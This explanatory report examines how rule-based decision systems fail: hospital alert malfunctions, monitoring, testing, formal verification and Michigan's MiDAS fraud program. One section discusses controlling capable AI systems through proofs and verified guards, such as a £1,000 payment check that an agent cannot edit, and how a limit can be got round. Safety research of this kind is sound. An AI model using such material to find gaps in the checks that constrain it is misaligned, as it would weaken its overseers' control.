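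A software upgrade meant to tidy up the code without changing its behavior filled the record of a healthy two-month-old boy with reminders to order mammograms, cervical smears and cholesterol tests. In another case, a rule about aspirin was correct and unchanged, but it relied on a separate service to identify which drugs belonged to the right class. After a restart, the service identified none, so the program classified every heart patient as untreated.

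### How common the failures are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw one at least once a year. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The researchers recruited them through a mailing list and don't regard them as representative. People who had seen a malfunction may also have been more likely to reply.

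*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) draws on a wider range of hospitals. The researchers carried out 92 interviews at five organisations, invited reports from others, and searched through alert records. They ended up with 68 cases from 14 sites:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sound design, but a mistake in building the rule | 14 |
| Mistake or omission in the design | 11 |
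| New code or term that the rule didn't include | 10 |
| Defect in the records software, usually appearing at an upgrade | 10 |
| Moving rules between computer systems, such as from test to live | 7 |
| Changed values or units, such as kilograms for pounds | 6 |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 |
| Alert text that didn't match the rule | 3 |
| Rule wrongly switched on or off | 2 |
| Shared component edited for the sake of another rule | 1 |

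The 14 building mistakes are authoring errors and the 11 design mistakes are mostly specification errors. Most of the other causes lie outside the rule. In 31 of the 68 cases, the alert worked at first and broke later, so even perfect testing before release would have missed the problem.

The last row of the table describes the clearest case of one rule harming another. A hospital used a single list of codes for coronary artery disease in several rules. An analyst corrected the list to repair one rule without knowing that another rule also used it, which broke that rule. Sharing a list is normally good practice because people only have to update it in one place.

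A shared list can change without anyone editing it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggests treatment for smokers who aren't already getting any. The rule checked a list of drugs that help people stop smoking, including varenicline, which was then available only as a tablet. In 2021 the American drug regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray was added to the list automatically because it had the same ingredient, and the alert stopped firing for smokers who used it for their eyes. One of the researchers found the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and wondering about the hospital's lists.

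The 68 cases can't show how often alerts fail, since they come mostly from people who noticed something and chose to report it. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, come closer to measuring a failure rate. They plotted how often each of 226 alerts fired over five years at a hospital in Portland, Oregon. The data covered 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert in use for one month). The graphs of 21 alerts looked odd. Eight had benign explanations, four showed malfunctions, and the researchers could not determine whether the other nine did.

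At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about one confirmed malfunction a year, or almost four if all the unsettled cases were malfunctions too. Before the study, no user or analyst at the hospital studied had noticed any of its four malfunctions.

- The hospital wanted doctors to order enoxaparin, a blood thinner, through a special form. Analysts put a dummy entry for the drug on the order list, and choosing it triggered an alert that sent the doctor to the form. In 2015 pharmacists updated the list and included the real entry. Doctors chose that one, and the alert almost stopped firing.
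- An analyst had to switch on a flu vaccination reminder by hand every autumn. It stayed off for two seasons because the analyst was on leave.
- An alert reminded staff in one cancer clinic to record patients' height, which they need for calculating chemotherapy doses. The alert stopped when the hospital discontinued the clinic's department code, which existed mainly for scheduling and billing.
- An alert suggested a drug against blood clots for patients with coronary artery disease, unless they were already taking one. In October 2010 someone lengthened the list of drugs that counted. This should have reduced the number of alerts, but it at least doubled from that day. Later it fell to just below its old level.

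Nobody could explain either change in the coronary alert, not even the pharmacy specialists who had been involved in the edit. The rule was explicit and written by people, but analysts overwrote rules when they edited them, so there was no earlier version to compare. The alert also depended on drug lists and patient records that had since changed.

### When hospital practice changes

An alert can go wrong even if the rule, the codes and the software all stay the same. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, from January to June 2023. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides, which occur when staff dismiss an alert without acting on it. Overrides of three of these kinds were rising sharply.

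One of the three alerts flagged patients whose isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides of this alert surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, until they made up almost a tenth of the total. The researchers asked a panel of more than thirty specialists about the alert, but the panel wasn't familiar with it. A technical group then examined the alert and found no error in its logic and no change to it during the period.

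Conditions at the hospital seem to explain the surge. Around that time, the Mayo Clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask against COVID-19, keeping the rule only around high-risk patients. Infection-control staff had wanted the alert to give them a list of patients to check, but a later change made it interrupt bedside nurses, who felt that such surveillance wasn't their job. Many of the nurses at the site were new, and its patients were unusually complex. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently, and only to infection-control staff.

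The evidence for the link with masking is mainly timing and interviews, and the study doesn't separate the effect of masking from the effects of staff turnover and the alert's design. It also doesn't measure harm to patients. But it is good evidence that an alert can be causing problems even when a search for faulty logic finds none. Whether a rule is outdated depends on how people now work, which isn't in the rule's text.

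### Why silence is harder to notice

The two Boston failures that produced extra alerts lasted days or weeks, while the two that removed alerts lasted years. Users complained almost at once about the extra alerts. A doctor who sees a reminder to order a mammogram for a baby boy knows that something is wrong. But when no reminder about lead testing appears, the screen looks the same whether the child does not need a test, has already had one, or is one of the thousands for whom the rule is broken. To notice the fault, the doctor would have to remember both that the child needs a test and that the system should have displayed a reminder.

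Another hospital relied on an outside service to judge whether doctors' orders for scans were appropriate. A connection failed, and no advice appeared for four days. Wright and colleagues report that the hospital received no complaints, although the rule normally fired over 1,000 times a day. An automatic monitor caught the failure because the number of firings had dropped to zero.

Surveys of known failures probably undercount alerts that fail to fire, because users mostly report what they see. Among the 68 cases, 33 involved alerts that fired when they shouldn't have and 18 involved alerts that failed to fire, but users had reported 37 of the 68. In Portland, where the researchers reviewed the graphs of every alert, three of the four confirmed malfunctions involved alerts that failed to fire.

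### Monitoring how often rules fire

Hospitals can look for silences by counting. Kassakian and colleagues tested control charts, a method that factories use to spot machines going out of adjustment. For a rule that fires c times a month on average, the chart's limits are

c − 3√c and c + 3√c.

If a rule's monthly count averages 100, it should stay between 70 and 130, and a count outside these limits calls for an investigation. The researchers also looked for weaker signs, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average.

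The charts suited only 154 of the 226 rules, because the others had no long stable period to compare with. Among these, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 rules whose graphs had looked odd to a human expert. They also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal, so only 29 per cent of the flagged rules had looked odd to the expert. That figure overstates the charts' accuracy, because the expert's suspicions were often wrong too. The researchers confirmed a malfunction in only three of the 62 flagged rules.

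Some false alarms are unavoidable. A count that varies only by chance will fall outside the limits about 0.27 per cent of the time. A hospital that checked 226 rules every day would get about 220 false alarms a year from this test alone. Wider limits would reduce false alarms but hide more real failures.

Rarely used rules have the opposite problem, because they can stop firing without crossing the lower limit. For a rule that fires nine times a month on average, that limit is 9 − 3 × 3 = 0. The test for eight low counts in a row would detect the failure, but only after eight months. A slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert is also hard to detect, especially if the software keeps updating the average.

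More complex statistics may do better. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison in which six statistical methods all found known malfunctions in four alert systems. But a known failure is easier to find than a new one among hundreds of working rules. Counts also miss any rule that fires at the usual rate for the wrong patients, or for the right patients with the wrong advice, as happened in 14 of the 68 cases.

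Monitoring is still worthwhile because it shortens the search for a cause. Kassakian and colleagues failed to explain nine odd graphs largely because they were looking for changes that were up to five years old. An analyst who gets a warning in the same week as a change can ask colleagues what they changed.

### Giving each rule an owner

Somebody has to investigate the warnings. At the Mayo Clinic, the people who requested a new alert reported on its value within three months of launch, but after that it was unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for it. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommend that every alert have a continuing owner in the part of the hospital that uses it. Digital Equipment had a similar arrangement for XCON. Staff sorted problem reports into wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistyped orders, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. For all but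 the misunderstandings, a named person had to get the right information and change the system.

A rule's owner can't do much about changes they aren't told about. In the amiodarone case, a change in another system meant that the rule needed an update. Wright and colleagues hold hospitals ultimately responsible for their rules but want software suppliers to provide tools that show, before anyone changes a code, which rules depend on it. An owner also needs a deputy, as the two missed flu seasons in Portland show.

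*Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in a single alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, most of them caused by mistakes in designing or building the alert. The team traced the causes mainly through clinicians' comments and by reading patients' records. This is practical for one alert in a research trial but hardly for 1,500 alerts.

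### Ripple-down rules

Another response is to change how people repair rules. Paul Compton and other researchers in Australia developed ripple-down rules in the late 1980s, after a program that interpreted thyroid tests had become increasingly laborious to maintain. In this method, an expert who sees a wrong conclusion attaches an exception to the rule that produced it and leaves the rule itself unchanged. The program considers the exception only in cases where that rule has applied. It also stores the case that prompted each rule, and the expert has to choose a condition for the exception that separates the new case from the stored one.

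The claimant phoned on Monday with her new address, before the letter sent to her old one came back. An expert sees that the returned-letter rule has marked the new address as unconfirmed. The case stored with that rule is that of a man whose letter came back and who had not been in touch. The expert looks for a difference between the two cases and adds an exception that leaves a new address as confirmed if the claimant gave it after the agency posted the letter. The exception doesn't change the result for the man or for any case that never reaches the returned-letter rule.

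The expert can therefore make a repair without understanding the whole rule base. In the basic form of the method, rules also don't add facts that trigger other rules, so the program can't produce a chain like the one that closed the first claim. The agency would have to handle suspensions and closures separately, and could recreate the problem there.

With this method, the expert may have to add the same exception to several rules, and a bad early rule stays in place while exceptions to it accumulate. The safeguard also covers only the stored cases. A new exception could give the wrong result for another person whose letter came back, and the expert would find out only when that case turned up.

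Ripple-down rules work best where an expert sees every conclusion, as in a laboratory where a specialist reads each report before it goes to the doctor. They would have done little to help the children in Boston, because when an alert doesn't fire, the expert has nothing to correct.

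## What testing and formal proof can show

Ripple-down rules check a repair only against stored cases, and ordinary testing similarly covers only the cases the tester ran. Determinism makes each test more informative, because one run shows how the system will handle that input for as long as the rules and stored data stay the same.

Testing every possible input quickly becomes impractical as a system grows, because each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Thirty conditions can combine in 2³⁰ ways, and a computer that runs 1,000 tests a second would need about 12 days to try them all. With 60 conditions, it would need about 36.5 million years, and even a million such computers working together would need about 36.5 years.

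The total is much smaller if the conditions belong to separate decisions. If 30 of the 60 conditions affect only one decision and the other 30 only another, the same computer can test both in 25 days. But authors can be wrong about which decisions are separate. Someone testing the benefits agency's closure rule would probably not think to vary whether a letter had come back.

### Choosing fewer tests

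Testers usually have to pick a small number of cases that are likely to expose faults. They often test each limit and the values just above and below it. For a rule that grants cover to people with incomes up to $1,500, they would try $1,499, $1,500 and $1,501. This catches the mistake of writing "less than" instead of "no more than". Random tests could easily miss it, because a thousand random whole-dollar incomes between $0 and $5,000 have an 82 per cent chance of not including $1,500.

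Another method tests every combination of values for each pair of conditions. Eight well-chosen tests can do this for 30 yes-or-no conditions, because each test covers one combination for all 435 pairs. These tests may miss a fault that appears only when three conditions hold together.

The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets a stricter target for programs whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers call it modified condition/decision coverage. For every condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing this condition can change the result while the others stay the same. Suppose a rule grants a benefit to residents who are disabled or over 65. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

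| Resident | Disabled | Over 65 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Grant |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Grant |

The first two rows differ only in residence, the first and third only in disability, and the last two only in age. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the first test would fail. A decision with 30 conditions can need as few as 31 such tests.

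However, the criterion applies only to conditions that are in the code. If the law also excludes people with private insurance and the programmer forgot this, the four tests still achieve full coverage but miss the mistake. Aircraft engineers therefore derive their tests from the written requirements and use coverage to find code that those tests missed. Tests derived this way reveal a forgotten exclusion if the requirements mention it. Testers can also invent a case for each mechanism, as Gárate and colleagues propose for abstention, but only for mechanisms they already know about.

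### Checking rules against one another

Some faults are visible in the rules themselves, so a program can search for them without running any cases. Four kinds matter most:

| Fault | Two rules that contain it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | If the applicant is under 18, refuse. If the applicant is disabled, grant. | A disabled 17-year-old qualifies for both answers |
| Redundancy | If income is $1,500 or less, grant. If income is $1,000 or less, grant. | The second rule adds nothing |
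| Circularity | If the applicant is poor, give housing aid. If the applicant gets housing aid, record that they are poor. | Each conclusion depends on the other |
| Gap | If income is below $1,500, grant. If income is above $1,500, refuse. | Someone with exactly $1,500 gets no answer |

Redundant rules can cause errors when one is changed and the other is not. If officials lower the first limit to $800 and overlook the second rule, people with $900 will still get the grant. In a program like MYCIN, which combines evidence from several rules, redundancy can cause errors immediately. Two copies of a rule with a certainty factor of 0.6 would raise the conclusion's certainty factor to 0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84, although there is no new evidence.

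Circular rules can cause a backward-chaining engine to loop endlessly. For example, if one rule infers housing aid from poverty and another infers poverty from housing aid, the engine may keep trying to prove each from the other. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a program called CHECK that searches for circular, conflicting and redundant rules in systems built with software from the aerospace company Lockheed.

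#### The ONCOCIN checker

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe an earlier checker in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982). They built it for ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. The checker keeps the number of combinations manageable by taking one decision at a time. It collects the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one chemotherapy regimen. It then lists every combination of the conditions in those rules and shows which rules apply to each.

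In one example, seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan. A blood count is "low" if it calls for a smaller dose, and the default rule applies only when no ordinary rule does.

| Blood counts | Chemotherapy cycle | First cycle after major radiation? | Rules that set the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | Yes | One |
| Normal | First | No | Default rule |
| Normal | Later | Yes | One |
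| Normal | Later | No | Default rule |
| Low | First | Yes | Two, with the same dose |
| Low | First | No | None |
| Low | Later | Yes | Two, with different doses |
| Low | Later | No | None |

All four rows for low blood counts have a problem. One of the two conflicting rules reduces the dose because of the blood counts, and the other doesn't. A doctor who tested the program only on patients with normal counts would have seen nothing wrong.

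The team ran the checker repeatedly while they were writing ONCOCIN's rules. It found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, which mostly arose because an author had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or regimen. Once, it proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense. When the team discussed why, they realised that several yes-or-no facts were really different values of a single fact. Both the specialists and the programmers found the tables much easier to read than separate rules. Suwa and colleagues give no count of the errors, so their evidence shows that the checker was useful but doesn't establish that it caught most of them.

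The checker shows gaps and redundancies to an expert instead of correcting the rules, because whether they matter is a medical question. It also combines only conditions already in the rules. For the five gentamicin rules, it would list combinations of age and kidney function but would not include dialysis. It would also miss a dose that was ten times too high if the rules gave that dose consistently.

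### What a run of successes shows

Testers can also draw cases at random from real use and estimate how often the program fails. If it fails on a share p of real cases, the chance that N random tests all pass is

(1 − p)^N.

After N tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/N. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in N tests would be below 5 per cent.

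A benefits agency that tests 3,000 random claims and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the program gets no more than 1 in 1,000 wrong. That still allows 100 wrong decisions among 100,000 claims.

Random tests are better at measuring a failure rate than at finding every fault. The agency described earlier receives 1,000 kinds of unusual claim, each making up one claim in 100,000. If its program gets all of them wrong, its failure rate is 1 per cent, and 3,000 random tests would turn up about 30 errors, nearly all of different kinds. The agency would then have a good estimate of the rate but would have found only about 3 per cent of the faults.

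The bound also assumes that future cases and conditions will resemble those in the tests. This assumption fails when an outside code or service changes after release, as happened with several of the hospital alerts.

For the most dangerous systems, running enough tests is impossible. A commercial aircraft's critical systems should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. For 95 per cent confidence, the 3/N rule would require three times as long.

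Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One is to combine several versions of the program, which brings back the problem of shared faults. The other is to predict future reliability from how quickly failures become rarer during debugging, but they concluded that this still needs too much testing. Their argument applies where one failure could kill hundreds of people. It doesn't count against testing a benefits program, for which a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be a sensible first target and 3,000 tests are practical.

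### Testing without knowing the right answer

A test is useful only if someone can tell whether the program passed. A crash is obvious, but a wrong tax bill looks much like a right one. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An expert who needs half an hour to work out the correct answer to each claim would spend 1,500 hours on a test of 3,000 claims.

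Metamorphic testing avoids some of this work by comparing a program's answers to related cases. A tester may not know the sine of a number x, but does know that it must equal the sine of x + 2π. If the program gives different answers for the two, at least one is wrong.

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied the method to OpenTaxSolver, a free program for American income tax. Working with legal and tax experts, they wrote 16 relations. One concerns two taxpayers, x and y, who are identical except that x is at least 65 and y is younger. Because older people get a larger deduction, the relation requires

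refund(x) ≥ refund(y),

where a negative refund means that the person owes tax. Another relation compares two couples whose income is too high for a particular credit. If one couple claims it and the other doesn't, their refunds should still be the same.

The researchers' tool invented taxpayers at random, changed the relevant facts and looked for pairs that broke a relation. It usually generated between 15,000 and 38,000 tests of each relation in 15 minutes. The 2018 and 2019 versions of OpenTaxSolver passed every test, but the next two did not. The table shows the five relations that failed most often:

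| Relation, as the law stood in 2020 | Tests failed, 2020 version | Tests failed, 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Spouses who file separately can't get the earned income credit | 82% | 0% |
| Couples with incomes above $56,844 can't get the earned income credit | 100% | 100% |
| Spouses who file separately can't get the education credit | 80% | 94% |
| Couples with incomes of $180,000 or more can't get the education credit | Over 99% | Over 99% |
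| Medical expenses below 7.5% of income don't affect the refund | 0.04% | 20% |

The researchers updated the relations each year to match the law. The first row improved without any repair to the program because in 2021 the law began to allow the earned income credit for spouses who filed separately, which made code that was wrong in 2020 correct.

These percentages are shares of invented tests, not of real tax returns. In the four rows about credits, the tests contain claims that the law forbids, so the fault is a missing eligibility check. An honest taxpayer who reads the instructions carefully would not run into it.

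A program can also satisfy every relation and still be wrong. If it pays everyone $100 too little, older taxpayers will still get at least as much as younger ones. The relations also depend on how people read the law, so someone who overlooks an exception can write a false relation or leave out the one that would have exposed the fault. But writing 16 relations takes much less work than calculating tens of thousands of correct tax bills, and adapting the relations to other years took little effort.

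### A proof about five rules

Formal verification can cover every case at once. One example is the set of five health insurance rules, which the engine tries from top to bottom. Rules 1 and 2 calculate income with and without a confirmed disability, rule 3 grants full cover for incomes up to $1,500, rule 4 grants limited cover for incomes up to $2,500, and rule 5 refuses everyone else.

Suppose the specification requires that anyone whose income is $1,500 or less gets full cover. The proof has three steps:

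1. The medical record either confirms a disability or doesn't, so exactly one of rules 1 and 2 applies. The program therefore calculates one income, and neither rule ends the run.
2. The engine tries rule 3 next. If the income is $1,500 or less, the rule's condition holds.
3. Rule 3 grants full cover and stops the run, so rules 4 and 5 can't change the result.

This proof covers every possible income, which no list of tests could do. People often use a solver to search for a counterexample, meaning an applicant with an income of $1,500 or less who doesn't get full cover. If the solver establishes that none exists, it has proved that every applicant in that income range gets full cover. If the programmer had put rule 4 before rule 3, the solver could return an applicant with an income of $1,200. If rule 3 had used "less than $1,500", the solver would find the only counterexample, an income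 of exactly $1,500.

The same proof would hold even if the policy staff forgot that only half of a disabled person's earnings should count. The disabled woman who earns $2,400 would wrongly get limited cover, but the theorem would still be true because the program puts her income at $2,400. To catch the mistake, someone has to specify how income should be calculated from earnings, and anyone who remembered to do that would probably have put the calculation in the rules too.

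The proof also assumes that the medical record is accurate, that the engine tries the rules in the stated order, and that the income field holds a number. It covers only the rules, so the database that supplies the record and the program that prints the decision letter could still contain faults.

### Where verified systems have failed

Systems with machine-checked proofs can still have bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested and read the code of three such systems that run across several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or caused wrong results.

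Eleven of the 16 bugs were in unverified code that connected the verified parts to resources such as the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. They also built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the bugs. Three research systems are a small sample, but the results suggest that a proof lets testers concentrate on a much smaller part of the program.

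More recent verified software still has such boundaries. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that its cryptographic library, libcrux, relies on unverified core system libraries. The company helps test them and sometimes finds bugs.

#### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that this does not show whether the mathematical model matches the code or whether the specification describes what people want. Both questions become more pressing when a language model writes the mathematical model, the specification and the proof.

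In an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. When the system translated the claim into formal logic, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the false claim became provable. A rule writer could make the same mistake by proving that a program treats every disabled applicant correctly under assumptions that no applicant can meet.

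People miss bad specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs together with proofs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. CLEVER's creators had accepted all of them. Some of these may be defensible readings of an ambiguous task, but even experts in verification evidently need someone else to check their specifications.

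### Large proofs in 2026

Cost used to be the main practical objection to formal verification. The seL4 operating system kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, and experts took years to prove it correct. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would change this. A model can safely produce invalid proofs because a small, trusted checker rejects them and the model has to try again.

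Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are programs that run a library on huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. The researchers turned each test into a theorem that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 such tests and took a few weeks.

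*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian news site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in a widely used library for reading XML files. This is strong evidence that proof finds faults that heavy testing misses.

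The guarantee applies only to the parts of each library that the tests exercise, when the program runs as a single thread on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other kinds of processor. The guarantee covers crashes and similar failures, but not whether the answers are right, so Robodebt's program could have met the same standard and still issued every one of its false debts.

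Where an exact standard exists, a proof can go further. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that a data-compression program in Linux follows its published specification. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) announced proofs about the unmodified code of the messaging service Signal. Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of machine instructions. A computer checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to trust the specifications and descriptions.

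Other researchers are extending such proofs to ordinary computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program on x86, the processor family in most PCs. One text-comparison routine has 316 instructions on x86, compared with 14 in a RISC-V equivalent. The theorem assumes a specific processor model, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. It holds even if the program crashes while starting up.

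A benefits program is in some ways easier to verify, since its rules may need only simple arithmetic and comparisons. But Signal's designers had exact definitions of security to work from, and few benefit laws are as precise.

### Combining proof, tests and argument

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining the different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

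Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish validation, which means checking whether the requirements would make the system safe, from verification. To verify a system, engineers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that any extra code does no harm. Verification can in principle be perfect, but validation can't, because it depends on finding the hazards and describing the environment correctly, which they consider among the hardest parts of engineering. In their terms, Robodebt failed at validation.

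With an assurance case, the same amount of testing can also justify a longer period of operation. Engineers who have examined a program's design may be 95 per cent confident that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite statistical work showing that n hours of testing without a failure then justify expecting about 10n more hours without one. Without that prior confidence, the chance of another n hours without a failure is only about 50 per cent. If a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start, and each year of safe operation would support the next.

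The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but think the practice is ethical as long as the early risk is already tolerable. A bigger weakness is that the 95 per cent figure is a judgement, not a measurement. Most programmers in the bankruptcy experiment trusted tools that were wrong.

### Proof as a route to AI safety

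Some researchers want to use proof to control AI systems far more capable than a benefits program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that provides checkable evidence that the AI will meet the specification in that model.

A proof covers every input within its scope, including those that an attacker or a very capable planner might find, while tests cover only a sample. A simple program can check the proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. The 2026 results make both points more persuasive than they were when the proposal appeared.

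But those results concern ordinary software, in which each machine instruction has an exact meaning. Harm to a person has no such definition, and any proof about it would have to assume that the world model is accurate. The company that blocks payments above £1,000 could prove that its AI agent will never make a larger one, but a fraudster could still get round the limit by splitting an invoice. Supporters can reply that a model may be deliberately cautious and that a guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty, but neither precaution can help until someone thinks of split invoices.

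A proof about software may not protect people if the software's perception is wrong. A carmaker might prove that its software never moves the car while its records show a person underneath. Cruise's taxi would have satisfied that theorem while dragging the woman, because the software had lost track of her. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative, partly because they think nobody can yet understand a trained network well enough to justify such confidence in it. They prefer to surround learned components with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by established methods. They accept that many guards will also need learned perception, and suggest adding independent sensors and restricting where the system operates.

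Proof is most useful for a narrow guard with a complete written definition of what it must prevent. A company can prove that every payment request passes through the £1,000 check and that the agent cannot edit the rule. People who know how the company's suppliers send invoices have to judge whether £1,000 per payment is the right limit.

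## Human oversight and legal duties

Laws and company policies often call for "human oversight" as if it were one job. It is at least four, and each can catch different faults:

| Task | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the rules before use | Wrong objectives, written bias, rules that misstate the law | Unforeseen cases, interactions among rules, later changes |
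| Reviewing single decisions | False or missing facts, cases that the rules fit badly | Faults in rules that the reviewer must also follow |
| Hearing appeals | Whatever the affected person can show to be wrong, including an unlawful rule | Errors against people who don't appeal |
| Stopping the system | Nothing by itself, but it limits the harm from every kind of fault | Faults that nobody has reported |

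Whether a rule-based system is approved depends on who reviews its rules. A senior committee at St George's saw nothing wrong with a program that marked down women. Approval also usually happens only once, so it can miss failures that appear later. Of 68 hospital alerts that failed, nearly half had worked at first.

A system is easiest to stop when something else can take over its work or when the work can wait. Stopping benefit payments harms people immediately, but an agency loses little by holding fraud accusations until a caseworker can review them.

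### Why a second look can repeat the error

A deterministic program's answer depends only on its rules and the recorded facts, so a careful reviewer who applies the same rules to the same record will reach the same answer.

Suppose a benefits program gets 2,000 claims wrong. In 1,200 of them the record is false or incomplete, and in the other 800 a rule misstates the law. What a reviewer can catch depends on what else the reviewer has to go on:

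| What the reviewer uses | Errors within reach |
|---|---|
| The record and the program's rules | 0 |
| The record and the law itself | 800 |
| The program's rules and a phone call to the claimant | 1,200 |
| The law and a phone call to the claimant | 2,000 |

A reviewer of the first kind adds a signature to each wrong decision, which may make it harder to challenge.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

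Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a rule-based program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 financial crisis (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). State auditors had also found that it might be overlooking millions of dollars in overpayments.

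The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes how the program worked:

1. If an employer's wage report didn't match a person's benefit claim, the program sent the person a questionnaire.
2. If no answer came within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the program recorded deliberate fraud.
3. If the person did answer, certain multiple-choice options also led to a finding of deliberate fraud, even if the person denied giving false information on purpose.
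4. The program demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If nobody appealed within 30 days and the debt remained unpaid, the program seized tax refunds, and the agency then took money from the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not establish. The rule that counted a failure to reply as fraud was especially harsh because the agency often wrote to people who had stopped claiming benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online benefit account, which she says she didn't see. The form did not warn that failing to reply would count as fraud. A year later the agency found her guilty of fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

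MiDAS also spread income evenly over time, as Robodebt did. Khadija Cole received a notice that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. Cole blames income spreading, but she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so hers is not a clear case of a false accusation.

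#### How often the accusations were wrong

The agency later reviewed all the accusations that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, with referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

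That is about 44,000 reversals. News reports usually give a higher error rate of 93 per cent, which comes from an earlier, smaller review in which the agency overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings (Associated Press, 2017). Both rates are shares of fraud findings, not of all benefit claims.

In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS had often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud, and the penalty depended on there being fraud.

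Cases with an investigator may have been reversed less often because investigators prevented some errors, or because the program referred stronger cases to them. Either way, 44 per cent is a very poor result for human review. The court found that staff could make fraud findings by applying the same logic trees as the program.

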